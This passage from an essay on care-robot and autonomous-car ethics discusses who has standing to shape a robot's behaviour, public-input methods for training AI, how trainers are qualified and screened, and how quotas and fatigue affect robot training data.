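Millar's argument, which he borrowed from medicine, fits the case of the evening pill better than it fits his own example. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, and a competent resident who refuses her pill likewise bears most of the risk. But the passenger's choice may kill a child whom nobody consulted, so the child has at least as much standing as the passenger.

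*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how such a choice might work in a car, using an imaginary knob with three settings. On "altruistic" the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, on "egoistic" it always saves its passengers, and on "impartial" it treats all lives as equal and minimises deaths.

Since a real car can only estimate who will die, they also described a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger gives her own life a weight x between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that person dying and takes the course with the lower score. Suppose x is 0.6 and swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, so swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, it scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%,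 driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on, although with equal weights it would swerve in both cases.

One of their reasons for giving passengers the knob is legal. Courts may excuse someone who saves his own life in an emergency by harming someone else, but a programmer who makes the same choice months earlier, in no danger himself, would find that defence much harder to use. Another reason is commercial. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would want to please car buyers, which would put pedestrians at greater risk.

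But passengers might well turn the knob the same way. Contissa and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who found in online surveys that people were comfortable with cars programmed to minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protected their own passengers. Most also disapproved of a law that would make everyone's car impartial. People can therefore answer differently as citizens than as customers, and a developer who asks them only as customers will miss their views as citizens.

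Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that letting each driver choose their car's ethics setting would probably make drivers worse off by their own standards, because it would create a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example with invented numbers, two drivers each face 10 units of risk if both cars are impartial. A selfish setting lowers a driver's own risk by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so if both drivers choose it, each faces 12.

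| First driver's setting | First driver's risk if the second is impartial | First driver's risk if the second is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 13 |
| Selfish | 9 | 12 |

Each driver is safer with a selfish car, whatever the other driver does. So both choose one, and they end up at 12 when they could have had 10. Gogoll and Müller concluded that a compulsory setting for everyone is in drivers' own interest, even though it might one day sacrifice them.

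Something similar could happen in a care home where forty residents share one robot. If relatives could program it to answer their own mother first, many would, and the robot would have no way to tell whose call mattered most. A setting that controls whether the robot accepts a particular resident's refusal is different, because her choice takes little away from her neighbours. Owners and users have their best claim over settings like this, whose consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses.

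*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor compulsory ethics settings. For a robot that learns, leaving out the setting seems unlikely to avoid the choice, because its demonstrators and raters would make it instead.

### What readers of a robotics website said

In 2014, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked readers of the website Robohub who should decide how the car responds in the tunnel problem. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer. Nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers.

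Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) sorted their reasons into types, which match the distinction between standing and expertise fairly closely. Of the reasons for choosing the passenger, 55% concerned a person's freedom to make such decisions, 12% the passenger being the one most affected, and 10% ownership. Of the reasons for choosing the manufacturer, 63% concerned its knowledge of the technology. Those who chose lawmakers mostly cited fairness, democratic legitimacy and the need for cars to behave consistently.

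The percentages are nearly worthless as a measure of public opinion. Just over 110 people answered, all of them self-selected and 93 of them men. The 12% who favoured manufacturers were about 14 people. The invitation to the poll appeared in Millar's article, which argues for letting drivers choose, so some respondents will have read his case just before answering. The question also asked them to imagine being the passenger, but not the child's father.

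A later poll by the same group is more similar to the pill case. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. She orders her care robot to bring her a drink. In a second case, a severely obese man who has had a stroke asks his robot for junk food. The poll received 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Among those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey, almost half thought a robot belonging to someone else never should. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

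These respondents had also selected themselves, but the inconsistency is interesting whoever they were. People seem to feel that an owner may do as she likes with her property, and then to doubt this once they see it stated as a principle. They have good reason to doubt it in a care home, where the home will nearly always own the robot. A resident's right to refuse medicine doesn't depend on who owns the spoon, and it would be odd if it depended on who owned the robot. (The cases do differ a little. Emma wants the robot to help her do something harmful, while the resident only wants it to stop.)

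Some respondents suggested compromises. One proposed that the robot should refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together, which seems better because they can discuss their disagreements before the patient wants a drink.

### The organisation that deploys the robot

A care home that uses a robot has its own claim. Its staff know how many nurses are on duty at night and which residents can't find the call button, and the home will have to explain itself to a resident's family if something goes wrong.

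It also tends to control everyone else's access. Robots in Scheutz's laboratory give people different levels of permission, accepting new facts from a trusted person but not from an untrusted one. In a care home, the management will usually decide who is trusted. If it includes the nurses but not the residents, it has largely settled who has standing to teach the robot before any teaching begins.

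The home's interests also differ from the residents'. Staff have to report every refused dose, an inspector may call about it, and a robot that gets residents to take more of their pills makes the home's records look better. This is a reason to be wary of letting the home decide alone how much weight the robot gives a refusal, though the home can still decide practical matters, such as when the medication round starts and which nurse gets the alert.

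A care home could at least tell people, before they move in, what behaviour it has chosen for its robot. This would be a worthwhile but weak safeguard. Few families looking for a place after a relative's bad fall have several homes to compare, and fewer still will turn one down because of how its robot handles medicine.

### The wider public

People who will never meet a particular robot still have some claim over the rules it follows. They may pay for it through their taxes, and they may meet similar robots. They can also be more impartial than the people involved, since most of them don't know whether they will one day be the resident, the daughter or the nurse.

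The Moral Machine website drew 2.3 million volunteers, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, but no one had agreed to act on their answers. The article also reported that many philosophers and engineers expect the website's dilemma of whom to save to be implicit in a car's routine choices, even if dramatic crashes are rare. The volunteers preferred to save the young, but in Germany an official ethics commission advised in 2017 against weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age, and the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving follows that advice. The German public influenced the rule through its elected legislature, which was free to follow a commission's advice over a popular preference.

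Developers of language models have tried to involve the public more directly in training. The clearest experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

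Polis doesn't simply count the votes. It sorts people into groups according to how they vote, then favours statements that every group supports. Roughly, it multiplies the shares of each group that agree:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A statement supported by 70% of each group scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. One supported by 95% of the first group and 30% of the second scores about 0.29, even if the first group is large enough to give it more votes overall.

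The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions for training a model. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including disability.

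Public input changed the model a little, made it no less capable and may have made it fairer. But this was a text model, and a care robot's developer should also notice what the method left out. Participants proposed both that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty first. Neither proposal had enough support across the groups to be included. A process that keeps only what everyone can accept is likely to produce sensible rules that don't cover the pill.

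In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised the document in some of the places where the two differed. Because the changes it announced were to the document, the project is weaker evidence than Anthropic's of how public input affects a model. In both projects, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

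### When the resident, her family and the nurses disagree

Anyone who collects views from all these people must then combine them. Suppose a care home asks everyone with a close interest in the robot what it should do after a competent resident's first refusal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | People | Accept the refusal | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40 | 30 | 10 |
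| Relatives | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| Nurses and carers | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 51 |

Under majority rule, the robot presses. Three quarters of the residents wanted it to stop, but they are outvoted by people it will never press. Fitting a reward model to everyone's choices, with equal weight for each vote, leads to the same result.

One lost vote might not matter much. If the home voted on ten matters and each person had an independent 40% chance of losing each vote, only about one person in 10,000 would lose all ten. But views about care tend to go together. A resident who wants to refuse her pill in peace may also want to choose her own bedtime and keep her door shut, and the same relatives and nurses may outvote her every time. Majority rule treats this persistent minority worst because it doesn't account for how often someone has already lost.

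A representative panel isn't necessarily better. If the home drew eleven of the hundred people at random and let them vote, the panel would favour accepting the refusal about 47% of the time, so the outcome would be close to a coin toss. The home could instead give each group a fixed share of the vote, but the result would then depend on the shares, and whoever set them would have more influence over the robot than any panel member. With a third each, support for accepting is (75 + 40 + 20) / 3 = 45%, and the robot presses. If residents have half the weight and the other two groups a quarter each, support is 52.5%, and the robot accepts.

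The advantage of a panel is that its members can talk to each other. A nurse might explain that she doesn't mind a refusal, only finding out about it at six in the morning. A resident might say that she would be fine with being asked once why she doesn't want the pill, but can't stand being asked repeatedly. Somebody could then suggest that the robot should put the pill away, ask once why, and tell the nurse. If 80% of residents, 70% of relatives and 70% of staff could accept that, the Polis formula would give it 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.39, compared with 0.12 for pressing and 0.06 for accepting the refusal. The new option scores highest, but the formula could rate it only because someone had thought of it. A panel also gives a persistent minority a hearing, though it can still outvote them.

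Separate settings for each community help a minority whose members live together. If the residents who value their privacy most all lived in one home, they could vote for a robot that stops at the first refusal. But if they made up 30% of every home in the country, they would lose every vote and gain nothing from separate settings. Giving each ward within a home its own settings has the same limitation.

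The division can extend to individual residents. Each resident could tell the robot on her first day whether to accept a refusal, ask once more or keep reminding her. The thirty who wanted it to stop and the ten who wanted reminders would then all get their way. The robot would have to learn the three behaviours and store each resident's choice, but it wouldn't need special training for each person. Whoever sets the default would still have power, because many residents will never change it. Accepting the refusal and telling the nurse seems the safest default for competent adults, since a resident who wants more reminders can ask for them. Residents whose competence is in doubt need a different process, and a robot shouldn't decide who they are. The robot will also need technical limits on what any user can teach it.

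Individual settings won't resolve the whole disagreement, because the pill raises several questions and people's standing differs on each. Whether the robot offers the pill again is mainly the resident's business. How quickly it calls the nurse also affects the nurse, who may be helping another resident who has fallen, so the staff should help to decide that. The daughter may be paying for the room and worrying every night, and she has a fair claim to know how the home trains its robot. But if her mother is competent and doesn't want her to hear about a missed pill, the robot should not tell her.

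## What qualifications a trainer could be asked for

A resident needs no qualification to tell her robot to accept her own refusals, such as when she declines her evening pill, because the choice is hers. Most of the robot's other trainers, such as a demonstrator in Wuhan or a rater working from home, are not affected by whether she takes the pill, so employers and governments can reasonably ask what they know and how well they judge. Existing exams mostly test whether a trainer can handle equipment and data.

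### Exams for trainers in China

China listed "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020 and published a national skills standard for it in 2021, as 杨, 丁 and 崔 reported in *“风口”下的新职业,你会考虑吗?*, a feature on new careers. The standard defines AI trainers as people who use training software to manage databases, set parameters, design how people and machines interact, and track performance. The definition doesn't mention deciding what a machine ought to do, although anyone who designs how a robot responds to people can hardly avoid it. Shanghai's AI industry association (上海市人工智能行业协会) offers certificates at levels 5, 4 and 3, with a minimum age of 16.

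Chinese skills standards normally include a section on professional ethics, but ethics can count for little in an assessment. In a 2026 Shenzhen contest for AI trainers, professional ethics carries 5% of the marks in the theory paper, and that paper counts for 30% of the final ranking (深圳技能大赛执委会, *深圳市第十六届职工技术创新运动会暨2026年深圳技能大赛—人工智能训练师职业技能竞赛技术文件*, 2026). A finalist who got every ethics question wrong would therefore lose 1.5 points out of 100. Contestants can prepare from a published bank of 500 questions, which supplies 70% of the theory paper.

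In the competition rules, "professional ethics" seems to mean being a good employee, since finalists are asked to obey the law, follow industry standards and be devoted to their work. In the three-hour practical, they take at least 50 photographs of screwdrivers, label them, train a model to recognise screwdrivers, and build a chatbot that answers questions about a staff handbook. They earn no marks for ethics in the practical, but the judges stop anyone who passes off downloaded data as their own or fakes a training log. This checks for honesty, which is worth having in a robot trainer, but it doesn't test how a contestant would treat someone who refuses a pill.

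The theory paper in Guangdong's exam for data labellers does not cover ethics. 广东省人力资源和社会保障厅's *人工智能数据标注专项职业能力考核规范* sets the weights at 15% for basic computing, 15% for networks, 10% for statistics and 60% for labelling and machine learning.

China only recently recognised robot trainers as a separate occupation. The government proposed recognising "embodied intelligence robot technicians" in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026), and did so on 9 September. Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) reported that the ministry still had to write the national standards for the new jobs.

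The first certificate had come out two weeks earlier, on 26 August. According to *三工视频·新360行之人形机器人训练师丨我是机器人的“班主任”* (柳, 2026), the robot maker Leju and an examination centre of the industry ministry led the work on it. Junior technicians have to do basic debugging, operate a robot remotely, collect and label data, and set parameters. The intermediate level adds fault diagnosis, more complex operation, data management and deployment. Senior technicians maintain equipment, handle several kinds of data at once and optimise the deployed models. None of these reported skills involves judging how a robot should treat people, though the full syllabus may have an ethics section, as other Chinese standards do.

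The same feature describes Tan Ning, a robot trainer in Qingdao who has a degree in education and had expected to teach children. She now repeats movements, such as picking up a water bottle, 1,000 times each. Her degree may well have taught her something about people who won't cooperate, but the certificate's reported contents don't include that knowledge.

Working standards may teach trainers the wrong habits. At one data-collection site, 央视财经 (2026) found that a robot's movements must not jerk or stall and that a recording is invalid if the demonstrator exceeds the task's standard time. This makes sense for preparing a bowl of oatmeal, which one collector there does about 300 times a day. But if a company applied the same rule to giving a resident her evening pill, it would discard the recording of a demonstrator who waited patiently while the resident made up her mind.

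Robotics professionals in Beijing, from assistant engineers to leading experts, can now apply for professional titles. The titles cover four fields, according to TechNode: core components, algorithms and software, complete machines, and system integration. Assessors focus on achievements such as patents, technical standards and successful products, according to 环球网's *北京首设机器人专业职称 今年7月启动首次评审* (2026).

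China has ethical guidance that applies to individuals. Under the norms in 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), people engaged in AI research and development should improve their "ethical literacy". More specific rules may follow. 杨 (2026) interviewed an official of the committee drawing up China's standards for humanoid robots, who described plans for safety and ethics standards that would cover training as well as deployment and make responsibility traceable. Those standards would be an obvious place for any requirement that robot trainers be examined on moral judgement.

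### How OpenAI chose its labellers

OpenAI tested its trainers' judgement, though for a text model rather than a robot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company selected about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Candidates flagged text that was toxic, sexual, political or otherwise sensitive, and OpenAI's researchers compared these flags with their own. Candidates also ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again measured agreement. They then wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but couldn't legally hire people by demographic category. It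 used rough cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two exercises and 6 out of 7 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively.

The labellers who passed OpenAI's screening later agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To check its results, OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed about 77% of the time. So the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. The paper also doesn't show that it produced a better one. To test that, OpenAI would have had to train a second model on unscreened labellers' work and compare the two models.

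Candidates passed the first two exercises by agreeing with the researchers. This is sensible if the question is whether a message contains a threat. On moral questions, it can quietly change who gets hired. Suppose a company sets 20 comparisons and requires 15 matches with its own answers. If a candidate matches each answer with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to 20

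where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. A candidate from group A, who agrees with the company 80% of the time, passes with a probability of 0.80. A candidate from group B, who agrees 70% of the time, passes with a probability of only 0.42. If equal numbers apply from each group, about 66% of the people hired will come from group A.

Suppose these are the two groups from the earlier pill example, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B favoured accepting a refusal. With an evenly split pool, the robot had no basis for choosing. After the screening, about 60% of the raters favour acceptance, the reward difference is +0.39, and the robot accepts. The numbers are invented, but they show how a test that doesn't cover refusals could determine how the robot responds to them.

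AI companies have since said more about the experts they consult than about ordinary raters. In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped with ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, including by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. Clinicians who scored the same replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so a professional qualification doesn't remove disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed at similar rates, although they judged different things. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 says that crowdworkers supply preference choices and safety tests through outside platforms. It describes the company's standards for their pay and welfare, but no test of their judgement. The robot-data companies in the 2026 reports describe hours, recordings and error limits.

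### What the European Union asks of people

As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or deploy AI to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use it on their behalf. The duty applied from February 2025. The European Commission later proposed that governments merely encourage such training, and the EU amended the article in 2026. AI literacy means having the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and being aware of its risks. A trainer could be AI literate in this sense and still believe that residents should take whatever they are given.

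The Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on what it does.

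These duties would cover some trainers only because they also operate or oversee a robot. A night nurse who corrects the pill robot is also operating it, and the home may have made her its human overseer. A remote operator who takes over a stuck robot is in a similar position. But someone who recorded cups of coffee in California two years earlier, or a rater who compared two videos, neither operates nor oversees the robot in the care home. The Act's rules on training data affect their work but set no qualifications for them. The law may therefore require training for a nurse who corrects one robot but not for someone who writes principles for ten thousand.

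A charter annexed to the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) proposed a "licence for designers" with thirteen points and a "licence for users" with eight, which sound closer to a trainer's licence. Designers should respect people's dignity and self-determination, build in kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable, and evaluate its risks together with potential users. Users should respect human frailty, turn off video during intimate procedures, and never turn a robot into a weapon.

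Neither licence requires an exam, has an expiry date or can be revoked, so both are in effect codes of conduct. Neither mentions trainers, though a nurse who taught a robot to bully residents would presumably break the rule against using robots unethically. The resolution was a request to the Commission and did not make the licences law.

The charter's code for research ethics committees is more useful as a model. Designers were to get a committee's approval before testing a robot in real surroundings or involving people in its design and development. Read literally, this would include hiring people to demonstrate and rate behaviour. The committee had to be independent of the research and include scientific, legal or philosophical expertise, lay views and at least one specialist in ethics. For projects in health or social services, it also needed people who used those services. No single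 member had to have all these qualities. Such a panel could write a care robot's principles, and a resident could sit on it without having to pass a pharmacology exam.

### Ethics consultants and guide-dog instructors

Two existing jobs resemble parts of a robot trainer's work. Healthcare ethics consultants advise hospitals on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. Since 2018, a commission set up by the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has certified them. Guide-dog instructors train an animal whose decisions can endanger its handler, and then teach the handler to work with it. California licensed them from the 1940s until the start of 2018.

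| | Certified ethics consultant (US) | Licensed guide-dog instructor (California, until 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Multiple-choice exam | Written and practical exams |
| Practice beforehand | 400 hours of relevant experience in the previous four years, plus a bachelor's degree | Three years' apprenticeship under a licensed instructor |
| Renewal | Every five years | Yearly, with continuing education |
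| Removal | The commission can withdraw the certificate, but the law doesn't stop the person from practising | The state board could withdraw the licence, which ended the right to work as an instructor |

The consultants' exam covers subjects close to the pill case, including consent and the refusal of treatment, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether someone listens to patients. In 2013, Eric Kodish and colleagues proposed in *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants* that assessors read a portfolio of each candidate's cases and then examine the candidate orally. This would show more about a person's judgement, but it costs far more per candidate and gives the assessors' opinions more influence. It might suit the few people who write principles for robots, but it is unlikely to suit thousands of raters.

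Guide-dog training has an advantage over an ethics exam because examiners can judge the instructor by how the dog behaves. California's law called for a blindfold test in traffic, in which candidates showed that a blind person would be safe with a dog they had trained. A good guide dog also has to refuse a command to step in front of a car, so an instructor must teach it when to disobey. A robot company could similarly train a test robot on a new demonstrator's recordings alone, then have an actor refuse the pill, change her mind, or turn her head away without speaking. If the robot pushed the cup at her mouth, the demonstrator would need more practice.

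The comparison with guide-dog instructors has limits. A single instructor usually does most of a dog's advanced training, but hundreds of people may train a robot, and a robot trained only on one person's recordings may be too clumsy to test. Bad recordings can also end up in every robot of the same model, while a poor guide-dog instructor endangers one client at a time.

### What each requirement would reveal

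A background check finds recorded offences, which matter if a trainer enters people's homes or can see into them through a robot's cameras. It doesn't show how the trainer will judge a robot's behaviour, such as whether a third reminder is rude. It is also hard to carry out consistently on workers in several countries, and it excludes people whose offences are old or irrelevant. In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, Megan Kurlychek and colleagues (2006) followed men in Philadelphia and found that after about seven years without trouble, former offenders were only slightly more likely to offend than men with no record. A check limited to recent and relevant offences seems fair for people who remotely operate robots in private homes, but it seems to serve little purpose for people who rate written descriptions at home.

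Domain knowledge is easier to test because the questions have checkable answers. A trainer for the pill robot should know that some missed doses are trivial and others dangerous, and that sudden confusion can signal illness. The usual test is a nursing or care qualification. Requiring one would shut out residents, relatives and most current demonstrators, so a company should do so only for tasks that use the knowledge, such as estimating the harm of a missed dose. A resident can judge whether the robot is pestering her without knowing how a drug works.

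Tests of moral reasoning are the hardest requirement to defend, although they look like the most relevant. In the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, people read a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife, and then rank the considerations they think matter most. The best-known score depends on how highly they rank appeals to general moral principles.

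Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test takes a different approach. People read arguments for and against an action and rate each from −4 to +4. The score is the share of the variation in their ratings that comes from the quality of the arguments:

C = 100 × (variation explained by argument quality) / (total variation)

The real test has 24 arguments at six levels of quality. With only four arguments about pressing the resident, three invented candidates might score like this:

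| Argument | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for pressing | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Weak, for pressing | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Strong, against pressing | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Weak, against pressing | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Candidate 2 favours any argument for pressing. Candidate 3 also leans towards pressing but can still tell a good argument from a bad one, and candidate 1 judges arguments only by their quality. The formula is attractive because a candidate who favours pressing can score as well as one who opposes it, which InstructGPT's agreement test didn't allow. But someone has to decide which arguments are strong. Lind and Rest both drew on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which ranks universal principles above loyalty and social order, and many thoughtful people would dispute that ranking.

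Some evidence suggests that the Defining Issues Test rewards a political outlook. In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone had Scottish students take the test once as themselves and once as somebody with different politics. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a left-wing radical would. They evidently understood the "advanced" considerations but hadn't ranked them first when answering as themselves. Supporters of the test reply that its scores predict people's views on public issues even after allowing for their politics. Even so, candidates can raise their scores by pretending, which is a problem if the test is used for hiring. A chatbot can also take the test for them. Kumar Tanmay and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, now an old model, scored about as well as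 graduate students.

A high score is also weak evidence of good conduct. Augusto Blasi's 1980 review, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, found that most studies reported some link between moral reasoning and behaviour, but often a modest one. The earlier finding that ethicists behave much like their colleagues is consistent with this. Situational judgement tests, which ask what a candidate would do in a realistic case at work, resemble the job more closely. Michael McDaniel and colleagues (2007) combined many studies of these tests, mostly in ordinary workplaces, and estimated a correlation of about 0.26 with job performance, which means the tests account for roughly 7% of the differences in performance between workers. Such a test can help a large employer choose among many applicants, but a low score would be a poor reason to ban a particular person from the work.

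If a company uses realistic cases, it should mark the explanation as well as the answer. The Shenzhen contest's procedure for practical tasks would work here too. Three judges mark each contestant independently, discuss the result if their scores differ by five points or more, and step aside if they have a connection to the contestant. Examiners could also include the same case twice in different words. An applicant who accepts a refusal in one version but presses in the other, without noticing the inconsistency, needs more training, whatever her moral views.

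The last candidate requirement is a declaration of conflicts of interest. From it, a care home could learn that the consultant writing its robot's principles also works for a drug company. A declaration is easy to make, but it depends on honesty and can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. When advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, their suggestions averaged about $16. When they earned more if the estimates were too high, the average rose to about $20, or about $24 if they also had to disclose this incentive. The advisers may have felt that warning people entitled them to exaggerate, or that they had to make up for being trusted less.

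A declaration of interests should cover money, jobs and family ties, and it should have consequences, such as taking the consultant off decisions about medicines. However, a home can't exclude everyone with an interest, because the resident has the largest interest, which is why she has a say. The declaration's main use would be to keep a panel balanced.

### Licences and gatekeeping

The best argument for a licence is that residents can't choose their robot's trainers or judge their work, and usually don't know who the trainers were. Employers have little reason to be strict if poor training becomes visible only years later in somebody else's care home. A licence would also give trainers something to lose. If one company dismissed a demonstrator for faking recordings, a public register would stop her from taking the same job at another company.

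But licensing tends to protect people who already have licences. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, found that more than a quarter of American workers needed a licence, that licensing often raised prices, and that most research didn't find it improved quality or safety. Guide-dog schools continued to operate after California closed its licensing board, and many follow the voluntary standards of an international federation. Companies could also easily avoid a licensing requirement for robot trainers by hiring demonstrators abroad, as some already do.

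Gatekeeping does extra harm in moral training. Customers pay a little more if a plumbing exam excludes a capable plumber, but if a moral exam excludes people who value, say, family duty over individual choice, the robot is trained without their views, and nobody who checks its ratings will see that they are missing. The people who write the exam may also have commercial interests. Leju presumably knows a great deal about operating humanoid robots, but a robot maker shouldn't have much say in a test of when robots ought to back off.

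A single licence for all trainers would therefore be a mistake. It seems better to ask more of people whose decisions affect more robots and could do more harm. A crude measure of a trainer's influence is the number of robots multiplied by the trainer's share of the relevant training. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robots of the same model, trained by 40 demonstrators, 1,000 raters and one author of principles.

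| Trainer | Robots affected | Share of the training of that kind | Robots × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident setting how the robot treats her | 1 | all | 1 |
| One of the raters | 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| One of the demonstrators | 10,000 | 1/40 | 250 |
| Author of the principles | 10,000 | all | 10,000 |

A company would then weigh each result by the worst harm the trainer could plausibly cause. A trainer who demonstrates how to lift patients needs more preparation than one who demonstrates how to fold towels, even if their shares are equal.

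On this basis, the resident would need only a clear explanation of her choices. Raters might get an hour's instruction and a few reworded cases to check their consistency. Demonstrators who show robots how to handle people would practise under an experienced carer, and an examiner would assess how the resulting robot behaves. A panel, rather than one person, should write the principles. It would have the mix of members that the European Parliament wanted for ethics committees. Members would declare their interests and serve fixed terms, and the panel would publish its reasons.

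The measure wrongly treats the shares as comparable across methods. It also underrates the night nurse, who scores 1, the same as the resident, because she corrects only one robot, even though her corrections affect forty people who didn't choose her. She already has a nursing qualification and can't complete a three-year apprenticeship before telling a robot to stop blocking a corridor. Half a day's training on how the robot learns from her would be reasonable, and the home could require a colleague's agreement before any correction changed how the robot responds to a refusal.

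## Supervising trainers and limiting what they can teach

An entry test shows how a trainer judged or moved on the day she took it. A demonstrator may be too tired by the end of a long shift to hand over a cup gently, and a rater's standards may change over three months without her noticing. Trainers also learn what their employer actually rewards, and a few people deliberately try to teach a machine badly.

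Fatigue affects how people treat each other as well as how they move. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (2015), Hengchen Dai and colleagues estimated that compliance with hand-washing rules among more than 4,000 hospital caregivers fell by 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift, though the caregivers presumably knew the rules just as well at the end. In *Take Ten-Thousand*, Chen reports a Beijing researcher's remark that people who demonstrated tasks by steering robots remotely often suffered fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive movement.

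A rater's standards can drift even when she is well rested. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge whether proposed scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier. Similarly, as training removes a care robot's worst behaviour, such as forcing pills on residents, a rater might start to find a second polite reminder unacceptable. She may be right to become stricter, but training a reward model on her pooled January and June ratings assumes that she applied the same standard throughout.

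### Quotas and pay

Several news reports in 2026 mentioned a target of 160 recorded movements a day for people who train robots in China. Hindustan Times' *China's new robot-training jobs pay up to $900 a month* and Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores* both took the story from the South China Morning Post. The figure seems to come from Liu Yun, a 40-year-old former car-industry worker who described her job at a Beijing studio to the mainland outlet Jizhou Studio, so it describes one workplace, not an industry standard. Large screens there ranked workers by productivity and accuracy. The leaders recorded more than 260 samples a day, while Liu found that washing dishes and wiping tables 200 times was her limit.

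A reporter for Guyu Lab, part of Tencent News, took a similar job and wrote an account of it, which Ginger River published in English as *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work*. Workers had to produce 155 valid records a day to earn 180 yuan, about $27. For each record, they repeated one movement for two minutes, and the sensors' signal-quality score had to be at least 90. Meeting the quota took more than five hours of recording, not counting breaks and failed attempts. A supervisor called out slow workers by name.

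After a few hours the reporter grew careless, and the electrode on one thumb slipped out of place, but the signal still registered as good. The reporter then stopped following the instructions for squeezing toothpaste, and lifted a water bottle one centimetre instead of moving it across the table. A student at the next desk did one repetition whenever the video called for two. The pressure pad had fallen off his finger, and he uploaded several records that had scored below 90. He stayed in the top three on the screen and expected the AI to work out which data was correct.

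This is one person's account of one site, and nobody has measured how the bad records affected a robot. But it shows how a quality check can fail while appearing to work. The software tested whether the sensors were picking up a force, and the workers soon learned that they could produce one without doing the task.

Some employers penalise pausing and talking to people, which a care robot needs to learn to do. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *一举一动胸中有数 机器人后另有高人*, ten-odd seconds without clear hand movement or turning to speak to a colleague can make footage invalid. Workers whose pay depends on valid footage then earn less. World Journal's *穿戴設備採集數據 河南農婦當機器人「導師」 日薪80元* describes a woman who records household chores on these terms, and only about half of her time counts. Under such a rule, a demonstrator who waited while a resident made up her mind would lose both the recording and the pay for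 it.

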